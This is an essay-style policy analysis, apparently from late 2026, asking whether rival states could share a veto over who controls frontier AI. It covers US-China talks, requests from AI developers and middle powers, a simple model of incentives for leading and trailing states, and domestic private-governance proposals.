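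China has not agreed to slow down either. A government plan from August 2025 aims to have AI agents and similar products in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could in principle meet these adoption targets while limiting frontier training, but no published outcome of the 2026 summits commits it to such a limit.

China is in second place and would gain from a veto that slowed American developers. Trump told reporters after the September summit that Beijing wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. But a reciprocal veto would also let Washington refuse to let DeepSeek or Alibaba control frontier AI, and Beijing can already block a foreign owner without one, as it did with Manus.

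Open models would make even a reciprocal veto unequal. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so their existing models would stay in use after a refusal. An American developer that kept its weights private could lose the use of its system if it were refused. American negotiators would have good reason to object.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for incidents, according to the White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times'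 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

The U.S.-China AI channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline let the two governments talk in an emergency but gave neither a say over the other's weapons. The AI channel is still vague. When it was announced, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

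When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

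None of this lets either country stop, inspect or replace the other's developers. If a Chinese company gained a decisive lead, the United States could use the channel to ask what was happening, but China could decline to answer. The two governments also continued to compete over chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

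As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Expectations for a wider agreement were low. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States was hollowing out the summit's agenda.

Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he dislikes multilateral control more than bargaining with Xi. If the United States ever accepted a limit on its developers, it would more likely do so in a private deal with China than in a treaty that gave Canada or Kenya a vote.

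### What the developers have asked for

Kratsios spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both chief executives said that no single nation or actor should dominate AI, Yeni Şafak reports. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Korea Times, 2026).

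Their specific requests were more modest. Amodei's included an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems to monitor progress around the world (Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal). At a G7 summit in June, Altman had called for an international forum to set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and help governments cooperate. He also told G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine" (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

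Taken literally, the warning about domination applies to OpenAI and Anthropic too. Press accounts of the speeches mention no procedure for deciding whether either company had become too powerful, and no offer to hand over a system if that happened.

The companies' interests explain the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models, so a common standard would require little more of them and might burden rivals that test less. A veto could put a company out of business. A developer would still welcome some vetoes, such as one against a competitor or a hostile buyer. It might also want foreign states to be able to stop its own government from seizing it, though it could hardly campaign for that while depending on that government for contracts and export licences.

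Google and Meta seem less interested than their competitors even in voluntary commitments. Neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron had organised and which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies signed on 9 November (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Two weeks later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that he called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". But a veto over which company builds a superintelligence would not prevent the loss of human control that worried him.

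### What middle powers have asked for

The leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal on 21 September 2026, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should publish safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access.
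- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request, for a meeting triggered by a capability threshold, comes closest to the process a veto would need. It would give states a chance to object before a developer's lead became permanent. But the appeal does not specify what states could decide at the meeting, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal neither creates an agency nor binds anyone. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has separately proposed a global body for "technological stability", which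 would help set rules and limits.

France led the Paris Call. Six governments signed it, five of which (Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) had also signed the September appeal. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public store of results. They also promised to follow safety standards overseen by "competent national authorities" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). American developers would therefore still answer to the American government. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that it lacks enforcement power.

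The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the subjects on which governments need quick results, while the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out. This matters because enforcing any veto would depend on verification, though the difference may only be an editing mistake.

Many of these governments are at least as worried about losing access to American models as about what American companies might do with them. After the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June, Macron urged it to share its best AI and promised more money for France's own industry in case cooperation failed (AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. A government that wants Washington to let its banks and hospitals use a model will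 hesitate to declare the model's developer unfit to control it.

### The argument from mutual fear

A veto might still appeal to rivals that distrust each other too much to agree on anything else. The argument has three premises:

1. Each state fears a rival's control of frontier AI more than it values choosing the controller itself.
2. States that cannot agree on who should have control can still agree on who should not.
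3. If all of them accept the same limit, each is safer than it would be in an unrestricted race.

If all three are true, even selfish governments should sign. A race without limits endangers the leader as well as the loser. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues that as the race nears its end, the country in second place has a strong incentive to cripple the leader's AI by any means necessary.

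#### The leader gives up most

The first premise depends on a state's chances of winning. Let p be the probability that a state's own side gains lasting control, and q the probability that its rival does. Let W be the value of winning, L the loss if the rival wins, and count an outcome in which nobody dominates as zero. Without a veto, the state can expect pW − qL. With a mutual veto that reliably stops both sides, it gets zero. It should therefore accept the veto only if

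L / W > p / q

| Position | Chance of winning (p) | Rival's chance (q) | Accepts if losing is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 20% | 3 times as bad as winning is good |
| Runner-up | 20% | 60% | a third as bad as winning is good |
| State with no developer | 0% | 80% | bad at all |

The percentages are invented, but in general the state best able to block an agreement has the least reason to want one. Optimism makes agreement harder, because two rivals who each believed they were ahead would both demand the higher ratio. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins".

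Fear of a rival can also lead a government to race. According to Frudd, Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He shares the fear behind the case for a veto but draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects his side to win.

Suppose the race itself could end in war or in a system that nobody controls, with probability r and harm C, and that a mutual veto would prevent this. The condition for accepting the veto becomes qL + rC > pW. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good and r is 10%, the leader in the table should accept whenever the disaster is more than four times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say a nuclear war is much worse than that.

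This is the best reply to the objection, but it requires a leader who takes the danger seriously. Trump used his General Assembly speech to dismiss warnings that AI could "kill us all", and he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules only if they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The reply also assumes that the veto ends the race. If states vetoed one developer and the others continued, much of the danger would remain.

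#### Deadlock protects incumbents

Some evidence supports the second premise. GCSP finds that the major powers increasingly worry about the same four threats: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. In May 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

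The protocol would be an agreed exclusion, but an easy one, because neither government wants a terrorist group to have such a model and neither would give up anything by saying so. Excluding each other's companies would be harder, because two governments can both fear engineered pathogens while each thinks the other should not hold a model that could design them.

When governments disagree, whoever already has the system normally keeps it. Diplomacy also moves more slowly than the industry. Seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent was still describing what the AI dialogue was expected to cover, while developers kept releasing new models. A developer that wanted to avoid a refusal could encourage its government to prolong the talks.

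Deadlock over whether to refuse a developer does less harm while several developers have similar capabilities, because they keep competing if none is refused. It becomes serious once one developer pulls ahead, which is also when that developer's government would gain most from blocking a decision.

#### Power without responsibility

Most states have no frontier developer to limit, although the third premise assumes that they all do. Reporter.gr says the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI, although several leading American developers also want global rules. If Norway voted to refuse OpenAI, American investors would lose money and American workers would lose their jobs. The United States might also lose a military advantage over China, and Norway would not have to defend Taiwan or Japan without that advantage.

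A foreign veto holder could refuse a developer carelessly or sell its vote. But Americans can also be careless with foreigners' interests. American voters and investors gain most from a risky American system, while foreigners share the damage if it goes wrong and have no vote. A veto would give foreigners some power over that risk.

The treaty could make other states share the losses from a veto. Those that voted to refuse a developer might have to stop using its services or help compensate its customers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants every country to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A government can do this without a treaty, and it is less likely to do so without good reason because its own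 country immediately loses the company's services. But a small market has little influence over a large developer.

A mutual limit on who may control frontier AI makes each state safer only if it binds the leading state. Otherwise the runner-up remains as frightened as before, and as tempted to attack a data centre.

### Starting with private governance at home

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in Kratsios's office in 2025, has proposed a form of oversight that needs no agreement between rivals. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how it would work:

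1. A legislature authorises a government body to license private organisations that set and check AI standards.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these organisations and earn its certificate.
3. In return, courts cannot hold the developer liable when a customer misuses its model to cause harm. The protection does not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer.
4. The private organisation can withdraw the certificate from a developer that breaks its rules.
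5. The government audits the private organisations and can cancel the licence of one that ignores violations.

One argument for starting this way is that governments often lack the expertise to write good technical rules, and legislation is slow to change, while specialised organisations could revise their standards as models improved. Another is that developers would join for the protection from lawsuits, whereas an international veto offers them nothing. A legislature can also create the system alone, without first persuading the Chinese government.

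The plan would suit American politics much better than a treaty, and other countries could build on it by admitting only certified developers to their markets. A certificate might also address some questions of control, for example by requiring that no single person be able to copy the weights or secretly change a model's instructions.

But private certifiers could become lenient, because developers would choose among them and could leave a strict one. Ball answers that the government would cancel a lenient certifier's licence, but this works only if the government wants strict standards. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would also matter little to a developer that kept its best system for internal use, or to a government that had seized such a system. A certificate covers conduct, so it would not help a foreign state that objected to any American control of the system. Domestic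 private governance could make states want a veto less often, but it could not replace one for states that mainly feared the American government.

### States without a veto

Any workable group of veto holders would leave most countries out. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, offers a useful standard for judging whether such a group would have a right to make decisions for others. Under this standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic governments. It must respect basic human rights, achieve something that states could not achieve without it, and act in line with its stated aims. Outsiders also need enough information to challenge what it does.

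A veto group could meet the third condition fairly easily, since countries without a vote would also benefit if the group stopped someone from dominating the world. Integrity would be harder, because if a member withdrew its objection to a developer in exchange for cheaper chips, the group would be using a common danger for private gain. Secrecy would also be a problem, because the best evidence against a candidate might come from spies, and other countries could not check it.

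The most obvious weakness of such a veto is the difficulty of getting consent to it. Even the September appeal, which requires little of anyone, began with countries that have about 6% of the world's people, or roughly 9% if the European Commission president's signature counts for the whole European Union. At the launch, Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American government signed. A veto that the United States and China shared privately would cover far more people, but every other government would have to accept the result.

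Outsiders would be affected whether the group refused or approved a developer. A hospital in Ghana might lose a model it relied on if the group refused, and Ghana would have to accept whoever controlled the model if the group approved.

Elected seats would help, provided that they did not each carry a veto. States could also borrow a rule from the UN. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, so that the country that cast it can explain itself. The Assembly cannot reverse the veto, but a treaty on frontier AI could let two-thirds of all UN members, currently 129 countries, cancel a refusal. This would only make the candidate eligible again, so states without a veto could correct an abuse without gaining the power to appoint a controller.
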